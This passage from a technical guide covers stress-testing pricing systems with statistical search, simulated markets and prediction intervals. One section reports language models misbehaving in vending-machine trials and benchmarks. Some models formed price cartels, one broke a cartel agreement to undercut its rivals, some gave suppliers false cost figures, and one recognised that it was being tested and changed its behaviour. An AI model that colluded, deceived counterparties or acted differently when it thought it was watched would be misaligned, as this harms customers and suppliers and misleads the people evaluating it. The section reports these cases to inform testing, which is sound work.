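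The tester must choose the scale of *d* carefully. An uneventful path, with growth of 0.5% every month, has a log-likelihood about 6 higher than the failing path. If the tester measured the gap in percentage points and set *R* to zero, the uneventful path would be penalized only 5 for not failing, so the program would rank it above the failing path. Multiplying the gap by ten would fix this.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, using Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations on the branches that have produced the highest rewards. They ran 2,000 iterations for each of 100 starting positions and found near-collisions from 18 of them. In a separate comparison with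 equal computing time, random simulation found none. For the other 82 starting positions, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

They also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was to replace did not. The search ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting positions and returned 27,000 sequences, 28 of which were such failures. When they swapped the roles of the two systems, the search found 39 cases in which only the older system failed. Before replacing a pricing model, a firm could use this kind of search to find conditions in which only the new model fails.

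The original method counts all failures equally, which is less suitable for pricing because a forecast that is 15% too high costs the invented firm more than four times as much as one that is 5% too high. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to include both severity and likelihood. The system it tests makes forecasts, so this use is also closer to pricing than the earlier ones listed in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), which are aircraft collision avoidance and autonomous driving.

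### Estimating the failure probability with fewer runs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw scenarios at random and count the failures. Suppose the wait stays at 40 days, so the invented tree model fails when growth is below about -1.7%. With the same normal distribution, this has a probability *P* of about 0.0008. For *n* draws, the relative standard error of the estimate is:

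√[(1 − *P*) / (*nP*)]

The tester needs about 120,000 draws to bring this down to 10%. A pricing model that takes 10 milliseconds per forecast could run them in 20 minutes, so many firms will not need a more elaborate method. Faster methods are useful when each run involves a slow simulation or an expert's judgment, or when failures are much rarer.

**Importance sampling** reduces the number of draws by making failures more common and then correcting for it. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, and gives each a weight to restore its probability under the original distribution *p*:

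estimated *P* = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) × 1{*x*ᵢ fails}, with *w*(*x*) = p(*x*) / q(*x*)

The term 1{*x*ᵢ fails} is one if the system fails in scenario *x*ᵢ and zero otherwise. The tester at the invented firm might keep the standard deviation at 0.7% but move the mean of the proposal from 0.5% to -1.7%, so that about half the draws fail. A draw of -1.7% has a weight of 0.0072, and one of -2.4% has a weight of 0.0003, because a draw that low would be much rarer under the original distribution. With this proposal, about 350 draws give a relative standard error of 10%.

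When there are many inputs, choosing a good proposal is much harder. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose it at each step of a simulation. The tests used a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian and two aircraft safety systems, whose failure probabilities ranged from 2 to 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 runs per estimate, the method's average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for plain simulation. The reference values for measuring these errors took 10 million plain runs per system.

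**Bayesian safety validation**, proposed by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, reduces the number of runs further by building a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of where the system fails. It needs only a pass or fail from each run and repeats four steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to the results so far. It predicts how likely the system is to fail in each scenario, and how uncertain that prediction is.
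2. Choose three new scenarios. The first is one where the surrogate is very uncertain, the second is near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and the third is a random draw from the predicted failures.
3. Run the real system on all three.
4. Add the results to the data and start again.

The method favours likely scenarios when choosing the first two, then gradually relaxes this preference to cover the rest. At the end, the tester runs the surrogate on a fine grid and weights each predicted failure by its probability.

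Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds runways in camera images, varying the aircraft's approach angle and distance from the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs. They estimated its failure probability at 0.0058, so plain simulation would have found only about six failures in the same number of runs. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. They had no true value to compare it with, but the method was accurate within 1,000 runs on three artificial problems with known answers.

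| Method | System tested | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing (Lee and colleagues) | Collision avoidance for two aircraft | 2,000 for each of 100 starting positions | Near-collisions from 18 starting positions |
| Importance sampling (Delecki and colleagues) | Pendulum, car and two aircraft systems | 50,000 per estimate | Average error of 6% to 18% |
| Bayesian safety validation (Moss and colleagues) | Runway detector | 999 | Estimated failure probability of 0.0058 |

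The numbers of runs do not show which method is most efficient, because the problems differ in size. The runway test had two inputs. One system in Delecki and colleagues' study, which keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, had six disturbances at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 values per run. A surrogate becomes slow to fit as runs accumulate, and a fine grid is impossible with 20 inputs. For a pricing system, a surrogate is best suited to problems with a few important inputs and an expensive reference check, such as an appraiser who can judge only 100 scenarios.

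### How the assumed tail changes the answer

All these methods estimate the failure probability under a distribution that the tester has chosen. The invented firm used a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives these results for the tree model:

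| Assumed distribution of monthly growth | Probability of growth below -1.7% | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0008 | Once in 100 years |
| Student t, four degrees of freedom | 0.0056 | Once in 15 years |

The probability is nearly seven times as high, although neither the pricing model nor the definition of an error has changed. More efficient sampling does not correct for choosing the wrong distribution. With 350 draws, the tester can estimate the probability under the normal distribution to within about 10%, but that estimate will be far too low if the t distribution is right.

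The firm may not be able to tell from its data which distribution is right. Over 300 months, the normal distribution predicts about 23 months with growth below -0.5% and the t distribution predicts about 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Extreme months would distinguish the two better, but the data doesn't include any.

Moss and colleagues stress that both the estimated failure probability and the likelihood of the most likely failure depend largely on the chosen distribution. They suggest learning it from flight data, which is reasonable for the angle at which aircraft approach a runway, since airlines record many landings. But a firm with no data from a slump cannot learn the distribution of falling prices this way.

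The proposal needs tails at least as heavy as those of the original distribution. If the original is the t distribution and the tester uses the normal proposal centred on -1.7%, the weights grow without limit in the far tail, and a single extreme draw can dominate the estimate.

Assumptions about how growth in one month relates to growth in the next can matter even more than assumptions about the tail. In the four-month example, the probability of an error is about 0.0002 if each month's growth is independent of the last. If the correlation between consecutive months is 0.7, the probability is about 0.006, roughly 25 times higher, because a bad month makes another more likely. Housing markets tend to move in long upswings and downturns, so a tester who borrowed the independence assumption from Lee and colleagues' aircraft tests could badly underestimate the risk.

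The tester should therefore report the probability as a range and say which assumption produced each end. If the managers would stop automated bidding whether the failure is expected once in 15 years or once in 100, they do not need to decide which tail assumption is right. They should focus their discussion on that assumption if they would stop at once in 15 years but not at once in 100.

### Failures that a search misses

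A system may fail in several separate regions of its inputs, and a search can find one and miss the others. Suppose the invented firm's model also overprices new flats by 8% when growth exceeds 2.5% a month, because developers then put many on the market at once. Under the normal distribution, growth has a 0.0021 probability of being that high, so for new flats this failure is more likely than the one in a falling market.

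The importance sampling proposal centred on -1.7% would produce such a growth rate about once in a billion draws. With 350 draws, the tester would almost certainly estimate the failure probability for new flats at about 0.0008, instead of the true 0.0030. The standard error would look no worse than before, because none of those draws would fall in the second region.

Delecki and colleagues observed this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the proposal towards the worst cases found so far. Their pendulum could fall to the left or the right, but the method sampled falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half. The estimates from its ten trials were close to one another, so a tester who repeated the method would have been falsely reassured.

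Searching only where failures seem likely can cause the same problem. On an artificial problem with two failure regions, Moss and colleagues allowed 90 runs and switched parts of their method on and off:

| Way of choosing scenarios | Share of runs that failed | Error in estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain areas only | 4% | 4% |
| Predicted boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
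| All three | 30% | 4% |

Choosing only predicted failures found the most failures but gave a poor estimate of how likely they were, so the number of failures found is not a good way to judge a search. Exploring only uncertain areas gave an estimate nearly as accurate as using all three, but found far fewer failures to learn from.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, try to cover the whole range of failures by working backwards. They estimate the probability *v*(*s*) that a simulated car will crash from each state *s*. It is 1 if the car has already crashed and 0 if the run has ended safely. Otherwise, it is the average over what could happen next:

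*v*(*s*) = Σ p(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′)

The program then draws disturbances in proportion to p(*x* | *s*) × *v*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the state that follows disturbance *x*, so that it produces each kind of crash roughly in proportion to its probability. At a junction with two cars, the share of runs that ended in a crash rose from 0.8% with plain simulation to 16.7%. With five cars, it rose from 0.11% to 22.2%.

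To keep the five-car problem manageable, they allowed only one of the other cars to do something unexpected at each time step. Their search therefore could not find crashes that require two cars to do something unexpected at once. A tester who simplified a housing market in the same way, by letting either growth or the wait change each month but not both, might miss failures that occur when both worsen in the same month.

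Repeating a search from many starting points, including some in rising markets, reduces the risk of missing a region of failing scenarios. The tester can also look for more than one scenario. Hurlin and colleagues define a set of failing scenarios that are almost as likely as the most likely one, however different they are from it. This set could include both a slump and a boom in new flats, but only if the optimiser searches both regions.

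### Failures that come from the scenario model

A search can also find failures that would not happen outside the simulation. It looks for failures that the scenario model rates as likely, so it can select scenarios whose likelihood is overestimated. Suppose 5% of the homes in the invented firm's records have five bedrooms and 5% are smaller than 45 square metres. If the tester treats the two as independent, the scenario model will make one home in 400 a tiny home with five bedrooms. The pricing model may price such a home badly because its training data contains none, so the search is likely to report it as an important failure.

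Lee and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. In some of their near-collisions, two aircraft were about to pass safely when one suddenly climbed or descended towards the other. Real pilots would do this even less often than the simulator assumed, because ACAS X warns them of nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, and the simulator left out these early warnings. Lee and colleagues also questioned whether aircraft could have reached the starting positions in one case.

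An expert should therefore check how each failing scenario could arise before a developer changes the pricing model to fix it. If the scenario is impossible, the tester should correct the scenario model and rerun the search, because the false failure may have drawn the search away from real ones. But the tester should not remove a scenario just because it is unusual, since even oil prices have been negative.

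The scenario model may also contain mistakes that hide failures, and an expert cannot find these mistakes by reading the search's results. Moss and colleagues suggest checking for them by flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the real outputs with the simulated ones. The invented firm could similarly feed recorded market conditions into its scenario model and compare the simulated resale prices with the actual ones. If they differ even in ordinary months, the tester has little reason to trust the simulated prices in a slump.

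## Testing the system in a simulated market

In every scenario so far, the tester decided in advance what the market would do, so the system's prices had no effect on it. In a real market, sellers decide whether to accept a bid, rivals respond to it, and completed sales become part of the data used to set later bids. Some errors arise only through these effects, so testing prices one at a time cannot find them.

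The invented home-resale firm could cause such an error by itself. Suppose it buys 30% of the homes sold in one town, and its managers raise every bid there by 5% for a month. The average recorded sale price rises by 1.5%. The firm estimates both of its model's inputs from recorded sales, so it overestimates each home's current value by 1.5% and estimates monthly growth at 2.0% instead of 0.5%. The linear model's next forecasts are nearly 8% too high, which exceeds the 5% tolerance. The firm's own bids have also pushed growth above 1.5%, the highest rate in the model's training data. If the firm had bought only 10% of the town's homes, the forecasts would have been about 2.5% too high.

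### The steps of a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test feeds the consequences of each price back into the system as new inputs. It has five steps:

1. List everyone who reacts to the prices, such as customers, sellers, rivals and suppliers, and write a rule for how each behaves.
2. Connect the rules to the pricing system. In each round the system sets prices, the simulated people respond, and the simulator updates sales, stock and market data.
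3. Run the system for many rounds, and repeat the whole run with different random draws.
4. Vary the behaviour. Rivals might undercut, add a markup or hold their prices still, and customers might become more sensitive to price or stop buying.
5. Record the profit or loss, the highest and lowest prices, every broken rule, and any price that keeps moving in one direction.

For the fourth step, the tester can write a list of behaviours or let one of the search algorithms from the previous section choose them. The number of rounds matters because a price that rises by a few percent a round looks normal at first.

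### Two booksellers and a $23 million textbook

In April 2011 a biologist's colleague tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen worked out the two sellers' pricing rules by watching their prices on the page.

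Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices rose by about 27% a day. The more expensive copy started at $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten daily increases at this rate bring it to about $23.7 million, matching the peak Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

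Each rule looks harmless on its own. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitors, and that bordeebook did not own the book and charged more so it could buy a copy if someone ordered one. If a tester had entered a rival's price of $50, profnath's rule would have returned $49.92 and bordeebook's $63.53, and neither would have seemed wrong. Both rules would also have passed a metamorphic test that requires the price to rise when the rival's price rises.

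Whether bordeebook's rule is safe depends on its rival. If its price starts at $100, three invented rivals would lead to these results:

| Rival's rule | Change in bordeebook's price per round | Price after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price at $78.70 | None | $100 |
| Undercuts by 0.17%, as profnath did | Up 26.8% | $14.6 million |
| Undercuts by 25% | Down 4.7% | $9 |

A tester who simulated only rivals with fixed prices would have approved the rule. The third case is also a failure, because the price could fall below what the seller has to pay for the book.

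Eisen noted that neither algorithm had a sanity check on its prices, but not every check would have worked. A limit of 1.5 times the nearest rival's price would never have stopped bordeebook, which always charged 1.27 times that price. The grocer's 10% limit on daily changes would only have slowed the spiral: starting from $134.97, bordeebook's price would have passed $1 million after 94 days instead of 38. A ceiling of ten times the cheapest used copy, or about $355, would have stopped the increases on the fifth day. It would have worked because the price of a used copy did not depend on either algorithm.

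### Why completed purchases have larger errors

A firm can also lose money in a market using a pricing model with no average error, because of adverse selection. People are more likely to accept an offer when the firm has mispriced it in their favor, such as when a home seller receives a bid that is too high.

Suppose the invented firm bids on 300 homes that will each resell for $300,000. Its forecasts are too high as often as they are too low:

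| Forecast | Bids | Bids accepted | Result for each home bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 100 | 10 | Earns $21,000 |
| Correct | 100 | 30 | Earns $6,000 |
| 5% too high | 100 | 60 | Loses $9,000 |

The average error is zero across all 300 bids and +2.5% across the 100 purchases. The firm had planned to earn $6,000 a home, but it loses an average of $1,500. If *e* is the error and *a* is the probability that the seller accepts, the general relation is:

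average error on purchases = average error on bids + Cov(*e*, *a*) / average of *a*

The second term grows when errors become more variable or sellers respond to them more strongly. Unfamiliar conditions can make errors more variable without creating bias. If the high and low forecasts in the example missed by 10% instead of 5%, and sellers accepted at the same rates, the average error on purchases would be 5%. The model would still be right on average across all its bids, but the firm would lose $9,000 a home, the most it can afford.

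Insurers face the opposite selection effect, because customers choose the quote that is too low. Suppose five insurers quote for the same driver, with independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The cheapest quote will be 5.8% too low on average. With ten insurers, it will be 7.7% too low, so a tester should vary the number of rivals as well as their prices.

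The firm can measure part of this effect in its own records if it keeps the bids that sellers refused. Many of those homes later sell to someone else, so the tester can compare the forecast errors on refused and accepted bids. The same records can supply the simulator's acceptance rates, although they describe only sellers in markets where the firm has already bid.

### Language models that set prices

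Some firms now let a language model run a whole shop, including its prices. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that employees talked the model into selling them goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. A fixed list of test prices would not have revealed this weakness, because the low prices came from conversations with customers.

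The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in the second phase, though people could still manipulate it. In a separate trial, Claude received $1,000 to run a kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s office and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

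Andon Labs also built a simulated version. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model tested went off course in some runs, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up. A tester who saw only one good run could therefore have approved any of these models.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current edition of the benchmark, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Simulated sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. In a second version, the Arena, several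 models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

The Arena can expose errors that the solo version cannot. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the sellers charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). In another, Futurism reports, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Neither price looks wrong on its own. If the firm forbids fixing prices with rivals, the cartel's price is an error because of how the model arrived at it, so the tester has to keep the messages as well as the prices to find it.

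Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six solo runs for each of three new models and four Arena games between them. The table compares them with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Average balance, solo runs | Conduct towards rivals in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games |
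| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times |

A tester could not have predicted the models' conduct from their balances. The conduct also changed completely between two versions of Claude Opus, so a firm needs to repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. All three new models still gave suppliers false information. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

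These scores measure how well a model runs a business through a year of mixed problems. To measure the effect of one unfamiliar condition, such as a doubling of wholesale prices in June, a tester would need to run the same year with and without it. Andon Labs reports Claude Opus 5's balance as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094, so five runs with the condition and five without might not reveal an effect that cost a few hundred dollars. Using the same weather and customers in both sets of runs would remove some of the noise.

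### Unfamiliar conditions when the training data are secret

The hypothetical firm owns its sales records and can check which growth rates are missing from them. A firm that rents a language model usually can't inspect the model's training data, which may include accounts of every major market crash. It also can't exclude a market condition from that data.

The tester can instead define unfamiliar conditions as those in which the firm has not checked the model's prices, even if they appear in the model's training data. The firm first lists the conditions it has checked, such as wholesale costs between $1 and $2, two rivals, and customers who either pay the listed price or leave without buying. The tester then adds conditions outside this list one at a time. For example, a supplier might double its price, a customer might ask for a discount by chat, or a rival might propose a price floor.

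A second problem is that secret training data may contain the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, relayed a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2. The model wrote that it remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that each item had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid 40% more for the same goods. Its average balance of $9,628 put it 12th, while Gemini 4 Carbon earned $16,484. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to the model's caution.

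A model that knows how a simulator calculates demand could set better prices there than in a real shop. A model that suspects a test could also be more timid, or more honest, than with real customers, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. In safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Testers of pricing agents have the same reason to measure the effect. Changing the product names and redrawing the demand figures for each test would at least make a published simulator harder to recognise.

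### Errors in the simulator

The main objection to a simulated market is that it reproduces its builder's assumptions. In the adverse selection example, the pricing model and its errors stay the same, but the result depends on how the builder thinks sellers behave:

| Assumed acceptances among 100 purchases (forecast too low / correct / too high) | Average error on purchases | Result per home |
|---|---|---|
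| 33 / 33 / 33 (sellers ignore the bid) | 0% | Earns $6,000 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 1.5% | Earns $1,500 |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 2.5% | Loses $1,500 |
| 5 / 25 / 70 | 3.3% | Loses $3,750 |

A builder who assumed the first row would see a healthy business, however many rounds they ran.

Running the test in several simulators, each with different assumptions about how people behave, shows how much the result depends on those assumptions. If the firm loses money in all of them, the tester can be fairly confident of a problem. If the results disagree, as they do in the table, the tester knows which behaviour to measure next.

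**Calibration to past shocks** means adjusting a simulator until it reproduces how people reacted to a real disruption. The tester should keep a second disruption aside to check the result, because several very different simulators can fit the same episode. The invented grocer sells 100 bags of coffee a day at $4.00 and 80 at $4.50. A straight demand line fits both figures, and so does a curve on which each 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 1.9%. At $6.00, the line predicts 20 sales and the curve 46. If the grocer's cost rose to $5.00 a bag, the most profitable price would be $5.75 on the line and about $10.60 on the curve, a price at which the line predicts no sales.

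The grocer could settle this with a small live trial, charging $6.00 in one shop for a day or two and counting the sales. A wrong guess would lose the grocer little money. Live trials can also show what a simulator has left out. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2 after running real vending machines. It has since given a Claude-based agent $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco and uses what it learns there to improve its benchmarks, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

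A live trial only tests the system under current conditions, so the invented home-resale firm cannot use one to see how sellers would behave in a slump. The customers in a trial may also be unusual. Anthropic's employees enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, and most shoppers would probably not try as hard to do so. A trial small enough to be safe may also be too small to move the market. If the home-resale firm tried its 5% increase on only 1% of the town's sales, the feedback would raise its next forecasts by about 0.25%, and the managers would see no sign of the 8% error that would occur at a 30% share.

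## Prediction intervals under unfamiliar conditions

A pricing model can produce a prediction interval instead of a single price. The interval is a range that should contain the realised price with a stated frequency, such as 90%, and its coverage is the share of realised prices that actually fall inside. In unfamiliar conditions, where intervals should widen, most methods widen them too little in practice and some do not widen them at all. A firm that stops bidding only when intervals become too wide may therefore keep bidding in unfamiliar conditions.

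### Noise and missing data

Researchers divide uncertainty into two kinds. **Aleatoric uncertainty** is noise in the outcome that more data cannot remove. Two identical flats can sell for different prices in the same week because one of them attracted two determined bidders. Another million sales would show how large such differences usually are, but not which flat will attract the bidders.

**Epistemic uncertainty** comes from missing data or a poorly chosen model, and more data can reduce it. The invented home-resale firm's tree and linear models predict different prices at -2% monthly growth because the firm has no sales from a month like that. Sales from a few real slumps would show which model's predictions were closer.

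Which price differences count as noise depends on the model's inputs. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* notes that valuation models usually lack the floor plan and the quality of the interior. Price differences caused by these features are noise for such a model, but a developer could remove some of that noise by adding the features as inputs.

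Where training cases are plentiful, most of the remaining uncertainty is noise, so prediction intervals that account only for noise can do well on a held-out test. They will be too narrow where the uncertainty comes mainly from a lack of training data.

### Three ways to build an interval

**Quantile regression** predicts the two ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, the developer trains one model to predict the 5th percentile of the price and another to predict the 95th. Each model minimises the pinball loss, where τ is the percentile as a fraction and *u* is the realised price minus the prediction:

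loss = τ*u* if *u* ≥ 0, and (τ − 1)*u* if *u* < 0

With quantile loss at τ = 0.95, a price $10,000 above the prediction adds 9,500 to the loss, and one $10,000 below adds only 500. The average loss is lowest when 5% of prices exceed the prediction. The resulting interval reflects the noise in the training data, but not the uncertainty about conditions the data doesn't cover. If the model is a tree, both ends of the interval stay flat beyond the training range, as its forecasts do. A quantile regression forest takes its percentiles from past prices, so it can never return a price higher than any in its training data.

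**Ensembles** use the disagreement between several models as a measure of missing data. If each of *M* models predicts a mean μᵢ and a noise variance σᵢ², and the average of the means is μ̄, the total variance is:

(1/*M*) Σ σᵢ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The left-hand term is the average noise and the right-hand term is the disagreement between models. Disagreement is useful only if the models extrapolate differently, and tree models don't. Suppose the invented firm trains five tree models on different random samples of its sales and asks each to price a $300,000 home at -2% growth. They forecast $293,600, $293,900, $294,000, $294,200 and $294,500, with a standard deviation of about $300. The actual price is $276,710, nearly $17,000 below the lowest forecast. None of the samples contained a month with growth below -0.5%, so each model's forecast stays constant below that point. All five therefore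 make the same mistake, and training even five hundred models this way would not increase the disagreement.

Neural networks in an ensemble can extrapolate differently, so their disagreement is more informative. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets. In the harshest tests, an ensemble of five networks tended to give wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. But the intervals were still too narrow, covering 60% of outcomes against a target of 95%.

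**Gaussian processes** start from a prior assumption about how smoothly the outcome varies with the inputs, which the developer writes as a formula called a kernel. Near the training cases, the data largely determine the forecast and the interval is narrow. Farther away, the forecast usually returns to a prior average and the interval widens to a prior width.

A tester would want this widening, but its size depends on the kernel, and the training data contain little evidence about which kernel is right far from those data. In a test on naval gas turbines, one kernel gave intervals twice as wide as the full range of outcomes, so they covered everything but were useless. A kernel that scored better on the training conditions reduced coverage to 80%. When Lawal and colleagues made the same kind of change on a dataset of building energy use, coverage rose from 8% to 48%. The return to the average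 can also move the forecast the wrong way. For example, it could pull a price forecast up during a slump, while prices were falling.

### Split conformal prediction with 99 errors

Conformal prediction works with any model because it sets the width of the interval from that model's past errors. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, a developer who wants 90% coverage could follow these steps:

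1. Set aside 99 sales at random and train the model on the rest.
2. Forecast the price of each of the 99 homes and record the size of the error as a percentage of the forecast, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th smallest as the half-width.
5. For each new home, give the forecast plus or minus that percentage.

*ARTEMIS* (2026), a paper on modelling financial markets, gives the general rule, which is to take the (1 − α)(1 + 1/*n*) quantile of *n* errors, where α is the permitted share of misses. With 99 errors and α at 0.1, this is the 0.909 quantile (0.9 × 100/99), which is the 90th smallest error.

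The rule depends on the new home's error being equally likely to take any place in the ranking once it is added to make 100 errors. It then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the actual price inside the interval. This holds even for an inaccurate model, but its intervals will be wide.

The argument depends on **exchangeability**, which requires the 100 sales to have the same joint probability in any order. Independent sales from a single unchanging market meet this requirement. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. The standard deviation of the actual coverage is about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration errors and about 1 point with 999.

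Careless sampling can break exchangeability even when conditions do not change. Lawal and colleagues predicted how long jet engines would last from many readings of each one. When they calibrated on readings from engines the model had trained on, coverage of new engines fell from 96% to 90%, against a target of 95%. Homes in the same building or sold in the same month could cause a similar problem, so a firm should consider setting aside whole buildings or months for calibration.

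### A 4% half-width in a falling market

Suppose the 90th smallest of the invented firm's calibration errors is 4%. For a home worth $300,000 today, the tree model forecasts $294,045 at any growth rate of -0.5% or below, so the interval always runs from about $282,300 to $305,800. If chance variation in resale prices is normally distributed and remains the same size in a slump, coverage changes as follows:

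| Monthly price growth | Average resale price | Share of homes that resell inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| -0.5% | $294,045 | 90% |
| -1.0% | $288,179 | 79% |
| -1.5% | $282,401 | 51% |
| -2.0% | $276,710 | 22% |
| -3.0% | $265,588 | 1% |

At a growth rate of -2%, a firm with 1,000 homes would resell about 780 of them below their intervals within a few months. The firm would get no advance warning from the intervals, because their width is the same in every row. A tester can find this fault without sale prices by lowering the growth rate and checking whether the interval widens.

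The linear model passes the growth part of this test but has the same weakness when homes take longer to sell. If they take seven months instead of four, its forecasts at -2% growth are nearly 6% too high, and an interval with a 4% half-width covers only about a quarter of the homes.

### Coverage by area in Oslo

The Oslo study tested conformal intervals on 26,362 apartment sales from 2016 and 2017. The researchers randomly divided the sales into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and repeated this 30 times. With a 90% target, overall coverage was close to 90% for every method they tried.

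Overall coverage can hide differences between areas. If coverage were 96% in one district and 84% in another of the same size, the overall figure would still be 90%. The researchers therefore averaged the absolute differences between each area's coverage and 90%. Using the same half-width in kroner for the whole city gave the largest average difference and the widest intervals.

Calibrating each district separately gave the smallest gaps between districts. On a finer grid, giving more weight to errors from nearby sales worked better, with the weight halving at a distance of 800 metres. Conformalised quantile regression, which applies the conformal adjustment to intervals from quantile regression, did well in most areas without local calibration.

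The best intervals had a median width of about 32% of the sale price, or $96,000 for a $300,000 home, so the invented 4% half-width is optimistic. With a half-width of 16%, coverage in the -2% market would fall only from 90% to about 84%, but the forecasts would be just as biased and the firm's average loss just as large. A firm with noisy prices could have nearly normal coverage while losing money on most of its homes, so the tester should also check whether the sale prices outside the intervals are mostly on one side.

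The random split mixed sales from all 24 months, so the results do not show whether intervals from 2017 would have held in 2018. The researchers leave this question to later work.

### How far coverage falls after a shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured this kind of failure on images. Their models estimated quantities such as the area of a skin lesion, not prices. All the intervals had a 90% target, and on two datasets without a shift they achieved it almost exactly. These are the results on the six real-world datasets:

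| Quantity | Test images | Conformal coverage | Coverage of an ensemble with noise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of an area | Different African countries | 87% | 87% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Hearts before contraction instead of after | 60% | 80% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans from the same collection | 89% | 87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 82% |
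| Area of cell nuclei | Tissue from another institution | 84% | 55% |
| Area of buildings | Rural Austria instead of two American cities | 64% | 81% |

Of five methods, the ensemble had the best coverage on buildings and the worst on nuclei. The reverse was true of conformal prediction. A developer who saw only the training images would have had no sound reason to choose either method.

Lawal and colleagues' tests are closer to pricing because they use tables of numbers, though they do not include prices either. On five datasets, every test case was beyond the training range of one input, such as the outdoor temperature for a power plant. The other two mainly involved concept shift. The table gives results for five of the 12 methods, with a target of 95%:

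| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, unfamiliar conditions | Average width, unfamiliar conditions (share of full range of outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, on trees | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| Quantile regression forest | 93% | 55% | 26% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 96% | 60% | 41% |
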